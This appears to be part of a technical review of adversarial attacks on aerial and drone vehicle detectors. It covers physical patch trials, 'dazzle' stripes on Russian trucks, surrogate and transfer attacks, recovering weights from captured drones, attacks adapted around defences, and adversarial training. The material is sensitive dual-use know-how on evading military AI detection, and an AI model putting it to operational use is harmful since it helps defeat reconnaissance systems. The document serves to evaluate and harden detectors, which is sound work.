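The calculation also assumes that the 21 attempts were independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. If attempts from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of attempts is closer to seven, and the bound rises to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test would need on the order of 100 pairs.

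The only success came at the closest range, which was outside the simulated altitudes, so it did not count towards the bound. RetinaNet's confidence fell from 0.570 to 0.356, which is a miss at the study's threshold of 0.50 but would not be one at 0.25.

SegFormer-B0 outlined the vehicle well enough in only five of the 24 clean photographs, so the researchers gave no success rate for it. They did not test YOLOv8n on the printed decals. The trial also provides little evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors, where paint and decals reflect light differently, the air may be hazy and the drone is moving.

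### Why the trials disagree

Du and colleagues concluded that printed patches are a realistic threat to overhead detectors. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the danger may be overstated. The trials differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
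| Altitude | 40 and 60 m | Mostly 122 m | Equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Patch | A0 sheet or strips | Up to 1.22 m square | Scaled-down decal on a cargo bed |
| Aim | Lower the car's score | Cause any detection error | Hide the vehicle |
| Measure | Ratio of average scores | Inspection of video frames | Share of detected vehicles lost |
| Result | Ratios of 0.197 to 0.748 | No effect found | 0 of 21 |

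The most important difference is probably how the researchers prepared the patches. Du and colleagues fitted theirs to a single place, viewing height and known size, while Hartnett and colleagues used patches made on other datasets at a very different scale. Shrestha and colleagues' simulations show how much such tailoring can help. When they optimised a separate printable decal for each of 24 images from SegFormer-B0's test set, the attack succeeded on all of them. A decal meant for every vehicle and altitude succeeded on 41.7% of the same images.

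From an altitude of 122 m, a patch covers a quarter as many pixels as it does from 61 m with the same camera. The two teams used different cameras, so the actual difference in pixel coverage could be larger or smaller.

The two groups also optimized their patches for different goals. Du and colleagues lowered the highest objectness score, which directly suppresses car detections. Hartnett and colleagues raised the detector's overall loss, and their digital patches mostly created false detections. On the drone-trained model, the larger patch sharply reduced mAP but left average recall almost unchanged, at 0.73 versus 0.77 on clean images. Such a patch might not hide the vehicle beneath it even if the patch's effect survived printing.

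Finally, the measures have different standards for a successful attack. A fall in objectness from 0.90 to 0.67 gives a ratio of 0.746, which Du and colleagues count as a partial effect. Someone inspecting the video would still see a box around the car and record the attack as a failure.

Shrestha and colleagues cite Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee as independent evidence that patches lose strength in physical tests. But Woo and Lee's outdoor figures match those of Du and colleagues, so the same trial is being used as evidence both for and against the physical threat. The side-street results are still good evidence that a carefully fitted patch can suppress an older YOLO model from 40 m. They do not support Du and colleagues' broader claim of a threat to satellite imagery, where their roof patch would cover only about 12 pixels. The desert trial shows that digital success may not carry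 over to physical use, but it is weak evidence against a patch designed for the right scale.

Hartnett and colleagues also object that an attacker has little reason to use even a working patch if a simpler method, such as ordinary camouflage, works as well.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In June 2026, reports described Russian military trucks painted with vivid white stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to find targets. The idea resembles the "dazzle" camouflage that navies painted on ships in the First World War. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes. Crews had painted the patterns in white over the usual dark green, covering most of the outside, including the wheels.

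Unlike an optimised patch, stripes need no calculation and no access to the detector. They only have to make the truck look unlike the vehicles in the training images. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), Russian vehicles often share the same camouflage and markings, which models learn as part of a vehicle's appearance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin describes the striped trucks as "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of examples the model has learned from.

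Paint also avoids many of the physical limits on patches. White and dark green need no special printer, and the pattern can cover the whole truck instead of one flat panel. Broad stripes remain visible at altitude. A 30 cm stripe would span about five pixels at 0.056 m per pixel, but only one in a typical satellite image.

Whether the stripes protect the trucks is much less certain, because the public evidence consists of photographs and expert opinion, with no measured detection rates. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from a London defence think tank, notes that the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also carries a thermal camera. White stripes do not necessarily hide a hot engine. TWZ adds that a human operator is often still involved in critical decisions, so the paint may matter most while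 a drone is searching on its own. A person watching the video might even find a striped truck easier to spot.

Experts expect any benefit to be short-lived. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys says a particular paint job would have "a brief shelf life", because Ukraine could retrain its models on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, an article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reports that AI experts hold the same view of any vivid pattern. Ukraine already trains models on frontline footage, so every striped truck that a drone films can become a training example. After retraining, the stripes could make the trucks easier to identify as military, since few civilian trucks have them. Russian crews could switch to another pattern, but they would have to repaint each truck, while Ukraine could send one retrained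 model to many drones.

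## What the attacker needs to know about the model

To optimise a patch or a perturbation, the attacker needs gradients from either the target model or one that behaves like it.

### What there is to know

| Knowledge | What the attacker can do with it | How easy it is to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choose a suitable loss and a similar model | Easy to guess, since YOLO code is public |
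| Weights | Calculate exact gradients | Hard if the operator fine-tuned the model in secret |
| Training data | Train a similar model | Easy for DOTA or VisDrone, hard for frontline footage |
| Preprocessing | Make perturbations that survive resizing and tiling | Defaults are public, an operator's tile size may not be |
| Thresholds | Know how far a score has to fall | The default of 0.25 is public, but operators can change it |
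| Defences | Design the attack around them | Usually hard |

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit images and see the results. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or have images similar to the training data. These definitions follow the US standards agency NIST (2025), which says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case.

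Researchers use the labels loosely. Winter and colleagues call their transfer tests black-box, although they trained every detector on the same COCO photographs. An attacker in that position effectively has the target's training data, which NIST would count as grey-box. An attacker would know less about a detector that an army had trained on its own secret footage.

An attack can fail because the attacker does not know a single setting, such as the detector's confidence threshold. Suppose an attacker stops optimising once every confidence score on a truck is below 0.25, and the highest is 0.20. A unit that has lowered its threshold to 0.15 will still detect the truck.

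### Public weights as a surrogate

A surrogate is a model that the attacker owns and attacks in place of the real target. Anyone can download YOLOv8's code and pretrained weights, and an operator who fine-tunes the model on secret images usually starts from the same files. If the new model has a different number of classes, Ultralytics' software copies the public weights into every layer whose shape matches. The backbone and neck therefore start identical to the public ones, and only part of the head starts from scratch. Fine-tuning probably changes the early layers less than the later ones.

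An attack transfers when both models react to the same pixel changes in a similar way. In the linear example used earlier for FGSM, the attack lowered a raw score by 9.6 because every pixel value moved in the right direction. Now suppose the attacker takes the directions from a surrogate, and that they are right for the target in a share q of the pixel values. If all weights are equally large, the target's score falls by

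9.6 × (2q − 1)

At q = 0.5 the surrogate is no better than guessing, and the score doesn't change. At q = 0.7 the score falls by 3.8, which lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.14. A surrogate that is wrong about 30% of the pixel values can therefore still produce a perturbation that hides the object. Real detectors are not linear, so the exact percentage means little for them, but the example shows why a rough copy of the model can be enough for an attack.

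Attackers can also improve the surrogate model. The public YOLOv8 weights cover COCO's 80 classes, which include "truck" and "airplane" but not "tank". Fine-tuning the surrogate on DOTA or VisDrone would bring it closer to a reconnaissance model. An army that wants to hide its own trucks can also film as much aerial footage of them as it needs for training.

The attacker may sometimes get the real weights. A drone that runs the detector on board stores them, so a unit that recovers a crashed drone could gain white-box access unless the operator encrypted the files. If the operator regularly retrains the detector, the captured model will match the current one less closely, but it would probably still be a better surrogate than the public model.

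### Why queries are seldom available

Without a surrogate, an attacker can send the target an image, read the boxes and scores, change the image slightly and send it again. The simplest method raises one pixel value at a time and records how the score changes. For a 640 × 640 image, estimating a single gradient this way takes 1,228,800 queries, or more than 11 hours at 30 images per second. Changing many values at once is more efficient. If surrogates are available, it is also more efficient to start from an attack made on them and use queries only to refine it.

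EBAD, the mislabelling attack in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, attacks several surrogates, queries the target and adjusts how much each surrogate contributes. It needs the target's loss to do this. Detectors don't normally return their loss to users, so Winter and colleagues classify EBAD as grey-box.

Black-box attacks that rely on repeated queries seem impractical against a reconnaissance detector, which usually runs on a closed network or aboard a drone and shows its output only to its operators. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open for normal use, but that reasoning fits a cloud service that sells image recognition. To test a patch on a reconnaissance detector, an attacker would have to print the pattern, park a vehicle under an enemy drone and guess from the drone's behaviour whether the detector had found the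 vehicle, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing this hundreds of times.

Querying the model is realistic if the attacker has an insider, a captured drone or a commercial product that contains the same model. A captured drone that can be queried probably also holds the weights, which are more useful. Most attackers would therefore have to rely on transfer.

### How well perturbations transfer

Winter and colleagues measured transfer digitally on VOC2007, a set of ground-level photographs. They did not test YOLOv8, and the most similar detector in their benchmark is YOLOX, which is also anchor-free.

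Their results for TOG, an attack from 2020, show that an attack can transfer poorly even between implementations of the same model. On the YOLOv3 implementation that TOG was made for, it lowered mAP from 78.7% to 1.9%. On another implementation of YOLOv3, mAP fell only from 75.8% to 59.5%. TOG's vanishing version lowered mAP to 17.2% on the first implementation and 66.9% on the second. An attacker who knew only that the target was a YOLOv3 could not have relied on either version to work.

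The newer OSFD attack transfers much better. It targets the network's internal features instead of its final scores, weakening the features that matter most for an object and strengthening the ones around them. It probably transfers better because different detectors often compute similar features even when their heads differ. The table gives the relative loss of mAP.

| Detector | Clean mAP | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN | EBAD made on YOLOv3 |
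|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8% | 91.3% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| YOLOX | 87.5% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 12.1% |
| DETR | 80.3% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 53.9% |
| DINO | 89.6% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 4.5% |

OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3 reduced YOLOX's mAP to about 14%, while EBAD left it at 77% and CAA, another mislabelling attack, at 78%. OSFD changed each pixel value by at most 7 levels, compared with up to 30 for EBAD. It took 44 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video, but an attacker could process the 400 tiles of a stored satellite scene in about five hours.

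DINO is a transformer detector, a type of network that compares distant parts of an image directly instead of relying on small sliding filters. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors, but their figures support a narrower conclusion, because OSFD cut the mAP of DETR, another transformer detector, by about 90%. DETR's backbone is an ordinary convolutional network, whereas DINO's is a transformer called Swin. OSFD did the most damage to DINO when the researchers generated it on Mask R-CNN, which also had a Swin backbone. The backbone may therefore matter more than the rest of the design, although DINO was also the most accurate detector in the test and no attack used it as a surrogate.

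*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) gives some support to this reading. It covers 3,540 surrogate-target pairs among 60 deepfake detectors. Attacks transferred better when the two models shared a backbone, training data, or pretraining data, and the attack method determined which of these mattered most. Deepfake detection is a different task from object detection, but a fine-tuned YOLOv8 normally shares both its backbone design and its pretraining with the public model.

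The deepfake results also show that a model can resist most attacks built on one surrogate and still be vulnerable to attacks built on another. Had Winter and colleagues used only Faster R-CNN as a surrogate, they would have measured a loss of 15.4% for DINO instead of 40.2%. Operators who want to know how exposed a model is should test it with attacks from several surrogates and look at the worst result as well as the average.

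### How well patches transfer

Patches made on one YOLO model often work on another. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against pedestrian detectors and found that a patch made on YOLOv5 had an attack success rate of 87.1% on YOLOv2. Patches made on YOLO models were less successful against other types of detector, reaching only 3.8% to 29.9% on Faster R-CNN and 16.2% to 61.9% on D-DETR, a transformer detector. Patches made on D-DETR succeeded on about 74% of targets against YOLO models.

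Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested patches on YOLOv8 in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. As in Adhikari and colleagues' tests, clean mAP was 100% by definition. A patch made on YOLOv8 lowered that model's mAP to 7.4% on the INRIA pedestrian images. Patches transferred between YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 lowered mAP to 8.9% in one direction and 19.9% in the other. The paper's text and table disagree about which direction is which, but both drops are large. The study had no unoptimised patch as a control, so part of the effect may come from covering the person.

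*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests patterns made of colour patches arranged like ordinary camouflage, and compares each with an unoptimised reference pattern as a control. Across several YOLO models, the optimised patterns lowered average precision for people by a further 37% on average. Optimisation therefore had an effect that carried over between models, though a smaller one than uncontrolled results would suggest.

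For drone images, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked three detectors that combine visible and infrared images. They used DroneVehicle, a set of drone images that shows each scene in both forms. The percentages are the share of targets that the detector no longer reported:

| Attack made on | Tested on YOLOv8 | Tested on C2Former | Tested on COMO |
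|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 88.9% | 90.6% | 59.3% |
| C2Former | 82.8% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| COMO | 78.4% | 87.0% | 64.2% |

An attacker who had only COMO would lose about ten points against YOLOv8 compared with one who had YOLOv8 itself. However, besides adding a patch, the attack uses software to cut the vehicle out of the infrared image and paste it back slightly to one side, which a physical sheet on a roof can't do. A random patch made YOLOv8 miss only 4.8% of the targets, but this control left the infrared vehicle in place, so it doesn't show how much of the result comes from moving the vehicle. All three detectors also had the same training data.

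In this table, the choice of target matters more than the choice of surrogate. COMO missed between 59% and 64% of the targets whichever model the attack came from, and C2Former between 87% and 91%. The printed-decal study by Shrestha and colleagues shows an even larger difference. The table gives the net attack success of the decal with digital colours:

| Model | Access | Net attack success |
|---|---|---|
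| RetinaNet | White-box | 1.9 points |
| YOLOv8n | Transfer | 2.6 points |
| SegFormer-B0 | White-box | 10.0 points |
| SegFormer-B2 | Transfer | 1.3 points |
| DeepLabv3 | Transfer | 49.4 points |

The decal had its largest effect on DeepLabv3, which the researchers had not used to make it, and almost no effect on SegFormer-B2, a larger version of a model they had used. Full knowledge of RetinaNet barely helped them. In this study, the need for a single printable decal to work on many vehicles from many positions seems to have limited the attack more than a lack of knowledge about the model did.

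### The VisDrone patches of 2023

Early drone results looked much more alarming. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023), Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, a different team from the one behind the decals, reported success rates of up to 80% with white-box access. In what they called a grey-box setting, they reported up to 75% on a model with different starting weights and 78% on a different architecture.

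They trained four YOLOv5 models on VisDrone, two small and two large. One of each size started from COCO weights and the other from scratch. They then optimised a patch on the small COCO-based model and pasted it digitally onto cars, at 30% of the size of each car's box. Their detailed results differ slightly from the headline figures:

| Target | ASR on cars |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5 Small from COCO weights (white-box) | 78.1% |
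| YOLOv5 Small from scratch | 75.7% |
| YOLOv5 Large from COCO weights | 79.0% |
| YOLOv5 Large from scratch | 69.0% |

The patch lost little effectiveness when the weights or model size changed, much as the MAR20 aircraft patches kept working across sizes of YOLOv8. But the surrogate and targets were trained on the same images, so the test provides little evidence about a target trained on secret ones. The researchers also removed every object smaller than 0.05% of the image, about 14 × 14 pixels in a 640 × 640 input, and many vehicles in reconnaissance images are smaller than that.

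Their own control shows how much of the damage any patch would have done. These are the mAP results for the small COCO-based model, with patches optimised to hide all four classes:

| Class | Clean | Random noise patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 87% | 70% | 27% |
| Truck | 46% | 14% | 3% |
| Bus | 64% | 25% | 9% |
| People | 68% | 53% | 3% |

Noise accounts for 32 of the 43 points lost for trucks, but only 17 of the 60 lost for cars. Averaged over all models, random patches cut mAP by 37% and optimised ones by 80%. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from the optimised pattern rather than from covering the object. This conclusion fits the results for cars and people well but those for trucks and buses poorly.

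Without a control patch, transfer also looks better than it is, because covering part of a car can hide it from any detector. Suppose a noise patch alone hid 30% of the cars. Subtracting that would reduce the white-box ASR from 78.1% to 48.1 points, and the ASR on the large model trained from scratch from 69.0% to 39.0 points. The optimised pattern would then have lost 19% of its effect in the transfer, rather than the 12% calculated from the raw figures.

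The later decal study's result of 2.6 points on YOLOv8n does not prove that the 2023 figures were wrong, because its decals were more constrained. They were limited to coarse detail, had to resemble an ordinary cargo design, often covered a smaller share of the vehicle, and were optimised on two models, neither of them a YOLO. The comparison does show that a 78% ASR for a digital patch, measured without a control, does not predict how many vehicles a printed patch would hide.

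### Resizing and tiling

An attacker also needs to know how the software resizes an image before detection. Winter and colleagues found this with AFOG, a white-box attack on DETR that calculates its perturbation after the software has resized the image. At that size, the attack lowered DETR's mAP from 80.3% to 13.2%. When the researchers resized the attacked images to their original dimensions and tested them again, mAP rose to 66.6%, so the attack lost about four fifths of its effect even though the attacker knew all of DETR's weights.

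Resizing blends neighbouring pixels. If the software averages four neighbouring values into one, changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels cancel out, but a rise of 8 in all four survives. An attacker who knows the resizing method can include it in every step of PGD, so that the gradient favours changes that survive. For a tiled satellite scene, the attacker would also need to know the tile size and overlap.

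Resizing the image restored most of the lost accuracy and took very little computation, but the attack did not account for resizing. An operator could easily mistake this result for evidence of a reliable defence.

### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. NIST treats adaptive attacks as white-box attacks and makes the attacker's knowledge of the defence explicit.

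Many tests of defences use fixed attacks instead. The researcher makes attacked images against the undefended detector, adds the defence and measures how much accuracy returns. This shows only that the old images no longer work, which almost any change to the system can achieve. Under the same type of attack, mAP was 1.9% with one implementation of YOLOv3 and 59.5% with another. Switching to the second implementation would look like an excellent defence in a test with fixed attacks, but an attacker could make new images for it.

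How an attacker adapts depends on the defence:

- If the defence blurs or resizes the image, the attacker runs each attempt through the same step and calculates the gradient through it.
- If the defence makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in the expectation over transformation used to train patches.
- If the defence rounds pixel values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker uses a smooth approximation of the rounding to calculate it.
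- If a second model looks for signs of an attack, the attacker adds that model's score to the loss and lowers both at once.

An adaptive attack can also fail because the researchers carried it out badly, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar problem in undefended models. They ran the same white-box attack on two models that differed only in their backbones. Over 3,000 steps, the attack's loss fell by 12% on the first model but rose by 8% on the second, where the optimisation was moving in the wrong direction. Someone who looked only at the final success rate might have concluded that the second model was robust.

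Two simple checks catch such failures. The attack's success rate should rise with the perturbation budget and approach 100% when the budget is very large. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as one transferred from a surrogate under the same limits. If the transferred attack does better, the white-box gradients are probably misleading, and the test needs repeating with another loss or starting point.

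Operators still have good reason to keep their weights, thresholds and defences secret, since secrecy takes little effort and forces an attacker to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. But they can't count on secrecy, because an attacker who captures one drone may recover all three. A sound evaluation therefore tests against an attacker who knows the defence, with results for surrogate-based attacks reported separately.

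## Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to make a detector harder to fool by changing its weights. The defender adds adversarial perturbations or patches to the training images, keeps the correct labels and trains the detector on the result, so that it learns to detect a truck even when there is a patch on the roof. Keeping the weights secret slows an attacker down but doesn't make the detector harder to fool.

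### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues, whose version of PGD appears earlier, add an attacker to this goal:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where δ changes no pixel value by more than ε

Here x is a clean image, y its correct labels, δ the perturbation, ε the perturbation budget, L the loss and E the average over all training images. The inner part, the maximum, is an attack on the current weights. The outer part changes the weights to lower the loss that the attack has just raised. In practice, each training step works like this:

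1. Take a batch of images and run PGD on them against the current weights.
2. Calculate the loss on the attacked images, using the correct labels.
3. Update the weights to lower this loss, and leave the pixels alone.
4. Take the next batch and attack it from scratch, because the weights have changed.

Suppose projected gradient descent (PGD) lowers a car's confidence from 0.82 to 0.10. The class loss for that car, −log(confidence), rises from 0.20 to 2.30, so cars like this one have the most influence on the weight update. After the update, the same perturbation might lower the confidence only to 0.40, but PGD then finds a new one that lowers it to 0.15. Training continues until PGD can no longer lower confidence much. If a defender perturbs the images only once, before training, the detector never trains on these new perturbations and may become robust only to the original ones.

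Against patches the formula stays the same, except that δ becomes a patch and the budget ε no longer applies.

### What it costs

One PGD step takes about as much computing as one ordinary training step, since both need a forward and a backward pass through the network. With ten PGD steps per batch, the defender runs 11 forward and backward passes instead of one, so training that would otherwise take one day takes about 11. Defenders therefore tend to train against a weaker attack than they test with. *PatchGuard* (2025), a study on finding anomalies in images, uses ten PGD steps in training and 1,000 in testing.

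The other cost is clean accuracy. Imagine a detector that gives bare ground a raw score of −2 and recognises cars from two kinds of evidence. A clear outline adds 3, of which an attacker can remove at most 0.5. Faint texture adds 2, but an attacker can turn this into −3, because the perturbation is stronger than the texture. On a small, blurred car the outline adds only 0.5. The table gives the resulting confidences:

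| | Detector uses outline and texture | Detector uses outline only |
|---|---|---|
| Large car, clean | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Large car, attacked | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Small car, clean | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Adversarial training moves the detector's behavior towards that shown in the right-hand column. The detector then finds the large car with or without an attack, but at a threshold of 0.25 it misses the small car even without an attack. If real detectors behave like this, adversarial training would reduce clean accuracy more on overhead images than on everyday photographs, because so many objects in overhead images are small.

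The measured losses in clean accuracy vary a lot. In *ARMOR*, a study of aerial car detection, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite drops of up to 20% for adversarial training in general, and a 36% drop in clean mAP for an early method designed for detectors.

### Which loss should the inner attack raise?

An image classifier has one loss, so the inner attack has one thing to raise. A detector has several, and they can pull a pixel in opposite directions. Take one pixel value in an image for YOLOv8, where the default weights are 0.5 for the class term and 7.5 for box overlap. If the class term has a gradient of +0.30 at this pixel and the overlap term −0.05, the weighted sum is

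0.5 × 0.30 + 7.5 × (−0.05) = 0.150 − 0.375 = −0.225

PGD therefore lowers the pixel value, which shifts the box but makes the car easier to classify. If this happens at most pixels, the detector trains mainly on attacks that shift boxes and learns little about resisting attacks that make objects vanish. The defender can instead run a separate attack on each loss and train on whichever attack does more harm, but with two losses and ten steps each, this takes about 21 passes per batch. Training against attacks on only one loss is risky because an attacker can target both, as Li and colleagues did with their aircraft patches against YOLOv8.

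Adversarial training can also focus on common classes at the expense of rare ones. In a satellite image with 50 cars and one aircraft, the cars dominate the total loss, so the inner attack concentrates on them and the detector gets little training in finding an aircraft under attack. Averaging the loss within each class first would give the aircraft as much influence as the 50 cars combined.

Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, address both problems. Their inner attack raises the losses for class, box position and confidence together, and a class-aware loss balances robustness across categories. They tested it on the PASCAL VOC photographs and on DIOR, the set of aerial and satellite images that Dai et al. attacked with PGD. The abstract reports "substantial improvements" in mAP under PGD and high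 accuracy on clean images but gives no figures, so it is hard to say how many more objects the detector would find. YOLOv8 also has no counterpart to the confidence loss.

### Perturbations: YOLOv3 on everyday photographs

The most detailed figures come from the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. They took a YOLOv3 model trained on COCO and trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the data) on attacked photographs from VOC2007. They then tested it on a separate set of VOC2007 photographs with the same attacks. Everything was digital. The table gives mAP in per cent, and the numbers after EBAD are its perturbation budget in levels:

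| Extra training on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD, 10 | EBAD, 50 | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 63.9 |
| EBAD, 10 | 75.4 | 36.9 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 66.2 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 73.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| ¾ OSFD, ¼ EBAD, 50 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 67.4 |

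Training on images perturbed by the OSFD attack raised mAP under that attack from 6.6% to 69.1%, while clean mAP fell from 75.8% to 73.5%. Much of the recovery was in locating objects, since APloc, which ignores class labels, rose from 5.2% to 73.8% under the same attack.

The two EBAD rows show the trade-off more clearly. Training with a budget of 10 levels barely reduced clean accuracy but left mAP at 39.3% against the 50-level attack. Training with 50 levels raised that to 66.0% but reduced accuracy on clean images by 7.1 points. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the detector. For Faster R-CNN, training on OSFD lowered clean mAP from 79.3% to 74.5%, about twice the loss for YOLOv3.

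The training set that mixed OSFD and EBAD had the highest average over the eight attacks in the full test, at 69.7%, compared with about 67% for OSFD alone. OSFD mostly disturbs where the detector finds objects and EBAD mostly changes their labels, so training on both addresses weaknesses that training on either one leaves. Mixing OSFD with CAA, the other mislabelling attack, raised the average only to 68.2%.

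Winter and colleagues also recommend training only on attacked images, and their results support this for training with CAA. When a quarter of the training images contained the attack, mAP under OSFD was 23.0%, compared with 53.0% when all of them did, and clean mAP was only two points higher. The case is weaker for training with OSFD, where attacking a quarter of the images was enough to reach 64.1% mAP under attack and 74.1% on clean images.

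Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. OSFD training raises YOLOv3's mAP by 62.5 points on attacked images and lowers it by 2.3 on clean ones, so average mAP improves only if more than about 3.5% of images contain the attack. An operator might still accept a lower average, since an adversary would choose to attack the images that matter most.

All of this assumes that the gain under attack is real, but the test is weak evidence for that. The test images were almost certainly made against the original YOLOv3 and never regenerated for the trained models. The paper does not mention regenerating them, and two results also suggest that this was not done. Extra training on clean photographs more than doubled mAP under the weaker EBAD attack, although those photographs contained no attacks. And the model trained on 50-level EBAD images scored 70.0% on images with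 the 10-level attack but only 68.7% on clean ones. A competent attack made against that model would have kept its score at or below 68.7%, because an attacker could achieve that by leaving the images unchanged.

The figures therefore show that the trained models resist old attack images, but not how well they would resist an attacker who has the new weights, or even one who makes new images using a similar model.

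The training had the same limitation, because the researchers attacked the photographs once, in advance, instead of after every update. They probably did this to save time, since OSFD takes 44 seconds per image. Attacking the 5,011 training photographs once takes about 61 hours on one graphics card, and repeating this for each of the 50 epochs would take more than four months.

### Patches: a new one after every retraining

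Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, let the attacker respond to adversarial training. They used patches to try to hide people in COCO photographs from YOLOv10, which, like YOLOv8, has no objectness score. They first optimised a patch against the ordinary detector, then retrained the detector on all of COCO with the patch pasted onto a quarter of the people. They repeated this for five rounds in total, each time optimising a new patch against the most recently retrained detector. All tests were digital.

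If too many of the people in the training images carry a patch, the detector may learn that a patch is part of a person and report people wherever a patch appears. The researchers checked for this by also pasting patches at random places in the test images.

As a control, they replaced the patches with plain grey squares, which lowered the detector's average precision for people (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) from 0.59 on clean images to 0.52. Any fall below 0.52 therefore comes from the patch's pattern. The test patches were optimised against the same detectors as the training patches but were never used in training.

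When each retraining used only the latest patch, the detectors stayed vulnerable. Average precision was typically about 0.42, or 0.10 below the grey-square level, and at worst about 0.36, or 0.16 below it. Using three new patches per round worked better. However, a detector retrained on second-round patches did worse against first-round patches than its predecessor had, so an attacker could have gone back to an old pattern.

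Keeping every earlier patch in the training set solved this, and doing so while adding three new patches per round gave the best results. Even then, patches optimised against the latest detector lowered average precision below the grey-square level. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough against this kind of attack. It reduced accuracy on clean images very little, with reported average precision staying at 0.58 or 0.59.

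Hardening a detector may also help attackers. In tests on 21 ordinary detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLO12, patches from later rounds of retraining tended to do more damage than those from the first round when the retraining had kept all earlier patches, although the trend was uneven. A hardened model could thus give attackers a useful surrogate for attacking unhardened models.

Five rounds are too few to tell whether the detector or the attacker would eventually win. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise, so the 15 training patches, three per round, need more than two days before any retraining.

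### Many patches, and a test with new ones

If variety helps, a defender needs a fast way to make many different patches. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) propose incremental patch generation in *IPG*. Their method optimises a patch on a random subset of about 550 images, saves the result, then repeats the process from the saved patch with a new subset. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while optimising a single patch on all available images took 49 hours. The new patches were slightly weaker, with an average ASR of 60.0% instead of 66.9%.

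They then trained a YOLOv5 model on COCO photographs, half of them clean and half with one of 50 such patches. Their ASR is the share of all objects that the detector misses, including those it would have missed without a patch.

| Patch on the test images | ASR before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| Patches used in the training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches made against the trained model | – | 58.8% |

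The detector improved by 46 percentage points against the patches it had trained on, but by only 3 points once the attacker made new ones. The perturbation results for YOLOv3 do not include this kind of test against new attacks.

The noise control suggests that the training taught the detector to cope with a noisy square on an object but did very little against the optimised pattern. Before training, optimised patches hid about 10 percentage points more objects than noise did. Afterwards, new optimised patches hid 41 points more than noise did. Lee and colleagues nevertheless regard the result of the training as a significant improvement in robustness.

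In the same study, the trained detector's mAP50–95 was 46.8% on clean images, but 75.5% with the familiar patches and about 75% with random noise. A patch covers part of an object, so it should make the object harder to find. The patched test images may have been easier for some other reason, but the detector may also have learned to treat a patch as a sign that an object is present. Bayer and colleagues limited the share of people with patches because of this danger. An adversary could exploit such a detector by laying patches on empty ground to create false detections.

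### Overhead images

No published study appears to have tested adversarial training of YOLOv8 on overhead images. This may be partly because the attacks needed to generate the training examples were designed for older detectors. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a 2026 review of 107 papers, found that almost every aerial attack lowers an objectness score. YOLOv8 outputs class scores but no objectness score, so a defender would first have to rewrite the attack to target class scores.

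Adversarial training has given encouraging results for classification. In *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, a model that classifies aerial images by type of disaster had an accuracy of 93.25% on clean images and as little as 21% under strong attack. After adversarial training, its accuracy stayed above 75% under every version of PGD tested. However, the model only assigns one label to each image and does not have to locate small objects, such as a car 15 pixels long.

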